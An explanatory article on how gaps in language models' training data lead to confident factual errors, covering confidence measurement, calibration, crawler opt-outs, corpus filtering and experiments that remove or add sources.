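# How gaps in training data lead language models to confident errors in law, medicine and history

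## What a coverage gap is and what counts as a confident error

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants run on such models. Developers create a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to fit a pretraining corpus, which is a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The model's parametric knowledge is what it can then state from those weights without looking anything up. The web has a great deal of text about some subjects and very little about others. A coverage gap is a body of knowledge that is absent from a model's training text or rarely appears in it.

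Models often answer questions about such material anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each reply was a confident error, meaning a wrong answer given without a hedge, or with high stated or measured confidence.

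### Why a model answers whether or not the fact was there

Software first cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable next time. It repeats this across the whole corpus. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, points out that the model gets only positive examples of fluent language. The model learns regular patterns, such as spelling and matching brackets, almost perfectly. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so unless it appeared in the text often enough for the model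 to learn it, the model has learned only what birthdays generally look like.

The model answers questions using the same process. It computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Unlike a database query, this calculation can't come back empty, because the probabilities always sum to one and some token always has the largest share. After the words "the landlord must give notice of", English text nearly always continues with a length of time, so the model is likely to produce one even if the corpus never contained the right one. "I don't know" is also a possible continuation, but developers usually have to make it more likely in post-training, the later stage in which they train the model to follow instructions and act as an assistant.

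### Four conditions that look alike from outside

A tenant on a small island might ask a chatbot how much notice a landlord has to give. If the statute requires 90 days and the chatbot answers 30, the error could have at least four different causes.

The statute may be missing from the corpus because it exists only in print or on a site that crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) could not access. In that case, rephrasing the question will not help the model recall the statute, although it could still answer 90 by luck or inference.

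The corpus may also have contained the statute, but too rarely for the model to learn it. One government page might include it while thousands of pages discuss the rules of larger countries. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), the expected change that a fact makes to the weights is proportional to how often the fact occurs, and later updates from more common material frequently overwrite that change. Kalai and colleagues tie the expected error rate to the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

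The corpus may instead have held an outdated version. Perhaps 30 days was the rule until a reform that came after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its text ends. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes stale recall, where a model repeats something that used to be correct, from confabulation, where it makes something up. Of the six open models in that study, Llama-2 had the earliest cutoff and produced the most of both. The cutoff itself can be hard to determine. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that tries to date what models have learned, found several models with more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training.

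In the remaining condition, the model learned the rule, but the question does not bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish such failures of recall from missing knowledge. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to just before the fact appeared, then had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. The fact counted as "encoded" if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts on at least one of these two tasks. It counted as "known" if the model passed the same threshold on each of four questions without the passage, two of which required it to name the subject of the fact from its object.

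GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Yet frontier models of this class could not directly recall 26 to 34% of them, and still missed 11 or 12% when they could write out their reasoning first. Larger models encoded far more of the facts. Google's smallest Gemma 3 model failed to encode 85% of them, while the largest failed to encode 23%.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a much smaller prompt, just the first token of the right answer, and let the model finish. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were longer than one token. The first token reveals part of the answer, so a correction does not by itself prove that the model had stored the fact. But random first tokens lowered accuracy in every model, and the models' own sampled reasoning also corrected most of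 the errors that the cue fixed. Stored knowledge is therefore the likelier explanation for many of these corrections.

These numbers can't be applied directly to the tenant's question, because developers probably give Wikipedia priority in training, and Calderon and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for other sources. A model is much more likely never to have learned a small island's tenancy statute than a fact from Wikipedia. Longer reasoning can help when the model has stored the rule, but a rule it never learned has to come from somewhere else, for instance through retrieval, which means fetching documents at answer time.

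### Paywalled, historical and jurisdiction-specific gaps

Much of the research literature sits behind subscriptions. A crawler may collect the free abstract of a drug trial but miss the full paper, including the table of side effects that a doctor would want. Paywalled papers may still be in the training data, though. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab, cites a report in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, ignored paywalls. Most of the developers in the review reported using well-known datasets of this sort.

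Historical gaps arise where records survive on paper or film but not as searchable text. The minutes of a colonial district council might fill forty boxes in an archive without appearing anywhere online. Badhe and colleagues note that poor recall of the past most affects communities whose records were digitised late or unevenly.

The tenancy statute is an example of a jurisdiction-specific gap, where the training data contains little text about the law of one place and a lot about the law of others. Badhe and colleagues describe models that can do well on bar exam questions but frequently invent answers about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. The categories overlap, and a nineteenth-century colonial ordinance in a subscription database belongs to all three.

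### Three ways to measure confidence

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer. A common method takes the geometric mean of these probabilities, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. An answer with two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

Researchers can also judge a model's confidence from what it writes, either a percentage that the prompt asks for or a hedge such as "probably". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats the percentage and the hedge as separate signals because human writers mostly express doubt with hedges rather than numbers.

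Researchers can measure agreement across repeated samples without access to the model's internals. They ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often each answer appears. If seven of the ten answers are "30 days", that answer scores 0.7.

These measures can conflict. In the birthday example, no reply contained a hedge, but three tries gave three different dates, so agreement was as low as it could be. The measures can also agree on a wrong answer. If the corpus repeats a repealed rule a thousand times, the model may well give that rule on every try, with high token probability and a high stated percentage, so all three measures would indicate high confidence.

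Token probability applies to a particular wording, so "30 days" and "thirty days" split the probability between them even though they make the same claim. When a model states its confidence as a percentage, that percentage is also generated text, and nothing in pretraining forces it to match the token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the token probabilities of the answers explained only 4.9% of the variation in stated confidence.

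The same error could also count as confident in one study and not in another because the researchers measured confidence differently. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they measured its probability. Across five open models and four question sets, the average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

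### Calibration, abstention and the knowledge boundary

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 60 of 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them (75%) right, a gap of 15 percentage points. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 of them (60%) right, so the gap is zero. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers, which here is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero.

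A system can be well calibrated without giving good answers. If it guessed every birthday at random and reported a confidence of 1 in 365, it would be almost perfectly calibrated and almost always wrong. It would also make hardly any confident errors, because it would warn the user each time that its guess was probably wrong.

Calibration can be far worse than in the worked example. On AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured an expected calibration error of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English, the two errors were about equal. The difference on AfriMMLU persisted where both methods chose the same answer. This suggests that stated percentages are least reliable in languages with less text online. However, the study used a different prompt for each measure, and such comparisons are fragile.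 In Kim and Kang's experiments, changing the text before the answer reversed which measure looked better calibrated in 8 of 20 settings.

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older o4-mini model abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. By accuracy alone the older model looks slightly better, although it made nearly three times as many errors. The hallucination rate also depends on whether abstentions are counted in the denominator. The newer model's rate is 26% of all questions but 54% of the questions it attempted (26 out of 48). For o4-mini, the rates are 75% and 76%.

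Ideally a model would abstain at its knowledge boundary, the line between questions it can reliably answer from its weights and those it cannot. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, makes this more exact with three nested boundaries:

- The universal boundary encloses everything that humans know and can put as a question with an answer.
- The parametric boundary encloses the facts for which at least one phrasing of the question gives the right answer a probability above some threshold.
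- The outward boundary encloses the facts for which every phrasing in a given test set does so.

The tenant's rule lies outside the parametric boundary if the model never learned it. If the model learned the rule but fails to produce it for some phrasings of the question, the rule lies inside the parametric boundary but outside the outward boundary. Researchers can only approximate these boundaries because nobody can try every phrasing.

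### Why the cause is hard to establish

Researchers would ideally search the training corpus to determine which of the four conditions produced an error, but they can't do this for most commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

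Even models with freely available weights can have poorly documented training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 open-weight and open-source releases against 24 criteria about pretraining. The average release met 8.9. Only three disclosed the mix of subject areas in the corpus to the required standard, and only two disclosed the mix of languages. Later releases are not always better documented. Meta's first Llama report listed its named sources with the proportion drawn from each, but the later Llama reports they examined have no equivalent list.

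Legislation has so far produced little of the detail needed to study coverage gaps. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks most of them to list the top 10% of scraped internet domains by volume of content, but not the individual works or the exact mix of sources. A small island's court website would probably not be listed even if a developer complied in full, and many developers do not. In August 2026 AIAL found 39 summaries. None named the specific websites the provider had crawled, and most providers that used Common Crawl did not say which version. By December, AIAL's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 summaries, with 46 models still lacking one. AIAL gave the summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra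 a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. California also has a disclosure law, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings, from OpenAI and Anthropic among others, as broad and generalised.

Many studies use stand-ins for how often a fact appears in training data. Calderon and colleagues use the page views of Wikipedia articles. Others use the population of a country or the number of publications on a disease. These stand-ins are sensible, but each can track several things at once. A country with few people may have little law online, but it may also publish in a language that the model handles badly, or have rules that differ from those of a better-documented neighbour. If error rates rise as population falls, a coverage gap is therefore a possible cause but not a proven one. Open models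 such as OLMo and Marin allow stronger tests because their developers release enough about the training data for others to reproduce it. Researchers can then check whether the relevant text is missing, though their findings may not hold for the commercial systems that most people consult.

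## What web corpora leave out, and what happens when sources are removed

Most of a pretraining corpus begins as a web crawl, and filtering software then discards most of what the crawler saved. Specialist text can go missing before, during or after the crawl. Researchers can count some of these losses, but a count doesn't measure how much worse a model's answers become. A few groups have tested this effect by training models with and without particular sources.

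### Text that crawlers cannot reach

Privacy rules keep hospital records off the public web. In *Biomed-Enriched*, Touchent, Godey and de la Clergerie (2025) looked for a substitute in published papers, which sometimes describe individual patients. They used the Open Access Subset of PubMed Central, a US archive of biomedical papers. The subset has about 4.5 million full-text articles, roughly 98% of them in English. Their classifier labelled about 2 million of the 133 million paragraphs in these articles as clinical cases. A little over 450,000 of those were high quality and came from articles licensed for commercial use. For many other papers listed in PubMed, the main public index of medical research, only the abstract is free.

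Digitised text can also be unavailable for training. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) report in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* that Norway's National Library has digitised almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country. To train on the copyrighted part of that collection, they needed consent from Norwegian rights holders and, for some paywalled newspapers, separate agreements with the publishers.

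Paywalls are more common on the sites that supply the most text. For *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) had annotators inspect sites that supplied text to the public corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 25% of the largest sites had a paywall, compared with 1.6% of a random sample. Sites with paywalls still supplied an estimated 4% of the tokens in C4, 5% in RefinedWeb and 11% in Dolma. Many such sites leave some articles free, and some may have added the paywall after the crawl.

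Commercial corpora may contain paywalled text too. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested OpenAI's models on 34 copyrighted books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher. They checked whether each model could tell original passages from paraphrases. GPT-4o scored 82% on the paywalled parts, where guessing would score 50%. The test found no sign of the books in the much smaller GPT-4o Mini, though a small model may retain less of its training text. All of the books were also in LibGen, a pirate library that is one possible source of paywalled text in a corpus.

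### Crawler opt-outs

Site owners can use a text file called robots.txt to list which crawlers may fetch which pages, but a crawler can ignore it. Few owners used it to restrict AI developers' crawlers before August 2023, when OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would respect the file.

Longpre and colleagues tracked the change in archived copies of these files up to April 2024. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites that fully barred at least one crawler run by a listed AI developer or web archive. By April 2024 the share was 5 to 7%. Among the largest sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33% in a year.

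Restrictions have kept growing. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited websites blocked GPTBot entirely and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl. Among the top thousand, 25.2% blocked GPTBot. These figures count sites and the earlier ones count tokens, so the two sets can't be compared directly. In the paper's sample of FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus of educational web pages, more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that by August 2025 barred Common Crawl from the same pages.

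Some kinds of site block AI crawlers far more often than others. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler in May 2025, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Companies that want customers to find them rarely block crawlers. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), whose company sells measurements of how visible businesses are in AI answers, found that 3.2% of 569 software and finance start-ups blocked a training crawler in October 2026. If crawlers obey these restrictions, new crawls will contain a larger share of marketing copy and a smaller share of careful reporting.

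This has not yet lowered the educational quality of crawled text overall. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored samples of FineWeb, the corpus FineWeb-Edu is drawn from. The share of tokens good enough for FineWeb-Edu averaged 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% since.

An opt-out normally affects only future crawls, because older copies of the pages stay in the archive. The developers of the Swiss open model Apertus, however, removed all data from websites that had opted out by January 2025, including pages crawled years earlier (*Apertus*, 2025). They kept the rule for the version described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Without such a rule, a model is more likely to be trained on an old version of an opted-out site than on nothing from it.

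Robots.txt files are also an unreliable guide to what a developer has collected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the files, but Longpre and colleagues note accusations that several developers bypassed them. Longpre and colleagues also found that 4.5% of the sites they checked mistakenly blocked crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise and left its actual crawler unblocked. Some newspapers with licensing deals, such as *Le Monde*, allow OpenAI's crawlers and block others, so one company's corpus may contain a newspaper that another's lacks.

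### Licences and terms of use

Many more sites restrict copying in their terms of service than in robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues estimate that 45 to 55% of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites whose terms limit how others may use the data. Most crawlers ignore these terms, but a developer who follows them has much less text to use.

This matters for law because a court can let anyone read its judgments while its website's terms forbid downloading the whole collection. The tenant on the small island might find the statute in seconds even though no developer had permission to train on it. Legal material from official sources is also scarce to begin with. By rough estimates, government sites of every kind and country supplied just under 1% of the tokens in each of the three corpora.

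Developers who check licences must decide whether to use sites that state no terms. The Apertus developers exclude datasets that permit only non-commercial or research use, and those whose licences require adaptations to be shared on the same terms. But they include web pages unless the site has opted out. For MINT-1T, a large collection of images and text, they considered keeping only domains in a database of known robots.txt files, and found that this would discard roughly 96% of the collection, compared with about 2% if they removed only the sites that had opted out.

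Rights holders can also narrow their permission after a model has been trained. De la Rosa and colleagues had planned to release the models they trained on openly licensed Norwegian text, but some rights holders saw how useful the data was and demanded that the agreements be reinterpreted. The team had to withhold those models and train replacements that left out about 1 billion words of newspaper text and performed about as well.

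### What filters remove

Filtering discards far more text than opt-outs do. *FLUX* (2026) counts the tokens removed at each step for part of a 2025 Common Crawl snapshot. Language identification removed 344 billion of 425 billion tokens, or 81%, and a set of quality rules removed another 1.4%. One of these rules discards pages on which too few of the words contain letters, so it could remove a table of drug doses or court fees.

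According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb keeps only pages that a classifier identifies as English with a score of at least 0.65. A regulation published only in Icelandic would therefore be excluded. To make FineWeb-Edu, the developers then applied a second classifier, trained on a language model's ratings of educational value. This reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

The second classifier also changed the mix of subjects. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports a larger share of "History, Culture, Politics" after filtering and a smaller share of "Business, Finance, Law". The latter category is too broad to show what happened to statutes and judgments. Much of the loss could be advertising by law firms, but a classifier that selects for teaching material may well give statutes low scores because they do not read like lessons.

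### Training with and without the opted-out sites

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how opt-outs affect a model's performance. They made a second, "compliant" version of FineWeb-Edu by removing every page that robots.txt rules, as of January 2025, closed to at least one crawler on a list. This version had 8% fewer tokens. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on each version, using 100 billion tokens and the same settings. They call the difference in test scores between two such models the data compliance gap.

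On ten general tests, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% and the compliant model 42.8%. The compliant model's lead comes from one test, Winogrande, where it scored 57.5% and the other model 52.2%. Winogrande measures how well a model identifies what a pronoun refers to, which has little to do with stored facts. On the other nine tests, the full-corpus model averaged 41.4% and the compliant model 41.1%. Some of the tests were also too hard to be informative for models of this size. Both models scored about 20% on CommonsenseQA, which is no better than guessing because each question has five options.

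The gap was clearer on Pinocchio, a collection of factual questions sorted by type. The compliant model did worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on false claims written to mislead models. Fan and colleagues suspect that the opted-out medical, mathematical and scientific sites contain many tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims.

### Why removing newspapers changed so little

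Fan and colleagues also tested what would happen if every newspaper opted out. They removed 1,158 news publishers from the compliant corpus, which cut its token count by about another 4%. The average on the general tests was 42.6, almost the same as before. Scores did not drop on Pinocchio's questions about political claims or about facts that change over time, where newspapers should matter most.

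The most likely explanation is that other sites republish the news. Fan and colleagues searched both versions of FineWeb-Edu for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with pages from nytimes.com. These documents made up 0.354% of the full corpus and still made up 0.267% of the compliant one. Some were articles copied onto personal websites, while others only quoted a passage. For medicalxpress.com, a medical news site, the share fell only from 0.702% to 0.637%. That site itself reprints material from elsewhere, and one match was an Associated Press report on the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan that another news site had also carried.

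A passage that survives in quotation may not include the detail needed to answer a question. To test this, Fan and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from *New York Times* articles. The model trained on the full corpus got 28.9% right, the compliant model 27.5%, and the model without news 27.3%; guessing among the four options would give 25%. Fan and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a loss of specific knowledge, but the differences could be due to chance, because with 1,000 questions each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

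Websites also republish famous sources most. Hundreds of sites may quote a *New York Times* story, but hardly anyone republishes the rulings of a small island's tenancy tribunal. The result for news is therefore a poor guide to what happens when the missing text existed in only one place.

### Returning medical sites late in training

In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues took a partly trained compliant model and varied only the last stage of its training. One version continued on compliant text alone. Each of the others also trained on opted-out sites from one field, in their natural proportion. The medical set came from nine sites, including WebMD, BioMed Central and the JAMA Network. They ran the experiment at two scales, with a last stage of 10 billion tokens after an initial 90 billion, and of 100 billion after an initial 1.6 trillion.

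They then tested the models on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical papers, and on Pinocchio's domain-specific questions, which cover public health and science. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Text in the last stage | PubMedQA, 100 billion tokens in all | PubMedQA, 1.7 trillion | Domain-specific facts, 100 billion | Domain-specific facts, 1.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
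| Compliant only | 57.4 | 61.4 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| With news sites | 57.2 | 61.2 | 41.3 | 44.7 |
| With medical sites | 57.0 | 63.0 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| With maths and science sites | 56.6 | 61.6 | 41.6 | 45.6 |

In the longer run, the medical sites raised the PubMedQA score by 1.6 points and the score on Pinocchio's domain-specific questions by 2.4. In the shorter run, the domain-specific score rose by only 0.6, and PubMedQA fell slightly. The gains may have been larger in the longer run because its last stage was ten times as long, so the model saw much more of the medical text. However, Fan and colleagues describe the gap across Pinocchio as less prominent with longer training, which is hard to reconcile with the larger domain-specific gain.

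These gains are close to the size of random variation. In the shorter run, adding medical sites raised the score on Pinocchio's questions about changing facts from 53.0 to 54.3, slightly more than adding news did. There is no obvious reason for medical pages to help there, so a swing of more than a point can probably arise by chance. The PubMedQA result is weaker than the domain-specific one. Its gain is hardly bigger than that swing, and equals eight more correct answers if Fan and colleagues used the standard test set of 500 questions. PubMedQA also normally supplies the abstract of the relevant paper, so a better score may reflect better reading of biomedical prose rather than more parametric knowledge.

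The comparison between fields is also uneven, because the medical sites held around 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for the news sites and 1.4 billion for maths and science. Medicine may have stood out partly because there was more medical text to return.

Fan and colleagues changed only the training data, so unlike researchers studying commercial models, they did not have to guess what the model had seen. The main weakness is that their models were small. Larger models memorise more of their training text, so removing a source might reduce their accuracy more, or they might make up for it by learning from rare copies elsewhere. The Apertus developers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on opt-out-compliant text, but there is no matching model trained on the full data, so nobody can calculate its compliance gap. Fan and colleagues also measured only accuracy, so their results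 are evidence about whether missing text leads to more wrong answers, but not about how confidently a model gives them.

### Removing a whole subject

The compliant corpus still contained plenty of medical text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove all medical text from a different corpus, FineWeb-Edu. They wanted to find ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, and used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They used a classifier to label each token as medical or not. In one version, they hid the medical tokens from the model during training. In another, they left these tokens in the context but did not train the model to predict them. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

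The effect was much larger than in the opt-out experiment. The filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored near chance on Indian medical entrance questions and on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Their scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in subjects further from medicine.

Rathi and Radford also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. It rated the answers of models trained with token filtering roughly 10 to 20 times less correct than those of an unfiltered model. Some answers repeated the word "bacteria" over and over. Others were, in Rathi and Radford's words, "mostly coherent yet totally false". One of these listed cancer and heart disease among the possible causes of dry lips.

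This is the most direct evidence here that a coverage gap can produce fluent errors, because the experimenters created the gap themselves. It doesn't show how often a large commercial model would respond this way. The models were small, many of their answers were visibly broken, and Rathi and Radford did not measure confidence.

Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect than removing tokens. An ordinary model needed about one 7,000th of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token removal, and about one 30th to match the one trained with document filtering. A document filter tends to leave in pages on other subjects that contain medical facts, such as an article on indoor farming that mentions *E. coli* and salmonella. Opt-outs remove text by website or section, so they leave these scattered facts in place too. This probably helps explain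 why Fan and colleagues found such small differences.

A gap in the data also does not have to lead to a wrong answer. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary ones. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused about twice as many new health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more questions on other topics. They suggest that a model can easily learn to distinguish the kind of text it was trained on from the kind it was not.

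### Adding copyrighted books and newspapers

Books can be used to study sources that few other websites reproduce. Books3 is a collection of pirated books that researchers used for training until copyright complaints led to its removal from the web. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested language models on 12,916 books, some in Books3 and some not, by asking them to fill in a missing name in a passage. Because books in the collection may differ from others in popularity, Jia and Nagaraj used the pattern of publication years in Books3 to isolate the effect of inclusion. Models were more accurate on books in the collection, and the difference was larger for less popular books. This fits the republication explanation, since people quote and discuss bestsellers widely online, while Books3 may be the only source for an obscure book.

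In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag objects that the reported gain of about 21 to 23% in some models is an artefact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. This is a serious objection to any claim that pirated books make models better in general. The narrow measure is more relevant to coverage gaps, though, because it tests whether a model can recall a detail from a particular text. *Stacked from One* (2026) uses a broader measure and finds that models whose further training lacked Books3 were worse at predicting text, but this is weak evidence about factual recall.

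In a Norwegian project, De la Rosa and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on about 40 billion words without copyrighted books and newspapers, and another on about 82 billion words that included them. Both models trained for the same number of steps. The second scored 6.73% better on average across 28 language tasks. Its dataset also contained more text in other languages, so the copyrighted works may not account for all of the gain.

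They then gave the first model extra training on separate parts of the protected collection. Newspapers alone improved its average by 6.37% and non-fiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40%. Some of the improvement may come simply from more training, but the drop with fiction suggests that the kind of text matters.

Newspapers helped much more here than in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. The tests were different, and the Norwegian newspaper collection, at 9 billion words, was large relative to the original dataset. Another possible reason is that Norwegian has far less text online than English, so fewer pages repeat what a newspaper reported. If so, a missing source would do more damage in a small language or jurisdiction than the English results suggest.

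The benefit of protected text almost disappeared when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. They suggest that Mistral either had already been trained on so much text that more made little difference, or had already been trained on material similar to the Norwegian books and newspapers. They could not tell which, because Mistral's developers had not disclosed its training data.

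## How often a fact appears and whether a model can recall it

Most specialist knowledge appears in training data, but on only a few pages among millions. Whether a model can recall a specialist fact depends heavily on how many documents contain it and on how large the model is.

### Counting the documents behind a question

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took a large set of trivia questions and estimated how many training documents a model could have learned each answer from. Their software tagged the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of text. For a question about where Dante was born, it counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough. Of the 300 matched documents they checked by hand, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something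 relevant.

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions that had around ten such documents and over 55% of those that had around 10,000. Among questions with fewer than five such documents, the total number of documents that mentioned the subject did not predict accuracy. Thousands of travel pages about a small island would therefore do little to teach a model the island's tenancy law.

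People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not harder in themselves.

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, ran the same kind of test on small models whose whole pretraining corpus is public. Models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions answered by more than 50 documents in the corpus as on questions answered by one to five. On a set of Google search questions, one of these models gave the exact answer to 19.6% of those with an answer in the corpus and 0.8% of those for which a search of the corpus had found no answer. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, got almost every question wrong, and their accuracy did not rise with the number of answering documents.

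*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views instead of document counts. On the 4,000 least popular of its 14,000 questions, three models, from one with 6 billion parameters to GPT-3, answered between 15 and 19% correctly. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since a person's nationality can often be inferred from their name.

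### Changing the frequency on purpose

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the documents cause the correct answers. They first trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the web corpus C4. They then picked 100 questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every matching document, about 30% of the corpus, and retrained the model from scratch on the rest.

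The retrained model did much worse on the questions that originally had many documents. The two models differed little on questions with few documents, because the original model had already failed most of them. The experiment is good evidence of a causal link for well-documented facts, but it can't show what one rare document contributes. It also compares having all the documents with having none, whereas a coverage gap often means having ten documents instead of a thousand.

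In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) controlled how often facts appeared by training models on web text mixed with generated biographies of invented people. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the details when the biographies made up 30% of the training text, but 80% of them when the biographies made up 40%.

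Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the training text, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after training on each one about 3,000 times. Discarding half of the biographies, so that the rest appeared more often, raised a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to 37%. In these small models, a fact's share of the training text mattered more than the number of times the model had trained on it.

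Forgetting may be part of the reason. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Chang and colleagues inserted fictional facts during pretraining. Each exposure slightly raised the probability the model assigned to the fact, and the gain faded unless the fact came up again. When a fact makes up a smaller share of the training text, the gaps between exposures are longer, so more of the gain may fade.

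### A formula for size and frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy and health, each with over 8 million works in the scholarly index OpenAlex, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with only 32 works.

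The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service, SourceVerify, looked up each one and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with real records. The authenticity score rose when fields matched and fell when they were contradicted. A language model then assessed whether the work was relevant to the topic, and the quality score, from 0 to 1, is authenticity multiplied by relevance. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors checked it against human ratings. The service agreed with the human ratings 94% of the time and never marked a fabricated reference as real.

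The formula is:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

- P is the model's number of parameters, in billions.
- S is the number of works that OpenAlex lists on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training text.
- α and β are the amounts that a tenfold increase in P or S adds to the sum in brackets.
- γ is a constant that shifts the whole curve.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and converts zero into 0.5.

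Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The models had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The best fit was α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19.

Model size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variance in quality across 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality score of 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, which is the same size, averaged 0.05.

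Smith and colleagues report that the share of variation explained rises to between 74 and 94% within single families of models. Those fits use only three to six models each, and they appear to use each model's average over all topics, which removes the variation between topics. It is therefore fairer to compare them with the 79% that size explains across the averages of all 16 models, and the improvement from looking within families is then smaller than it first seems.

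### Signal and interference

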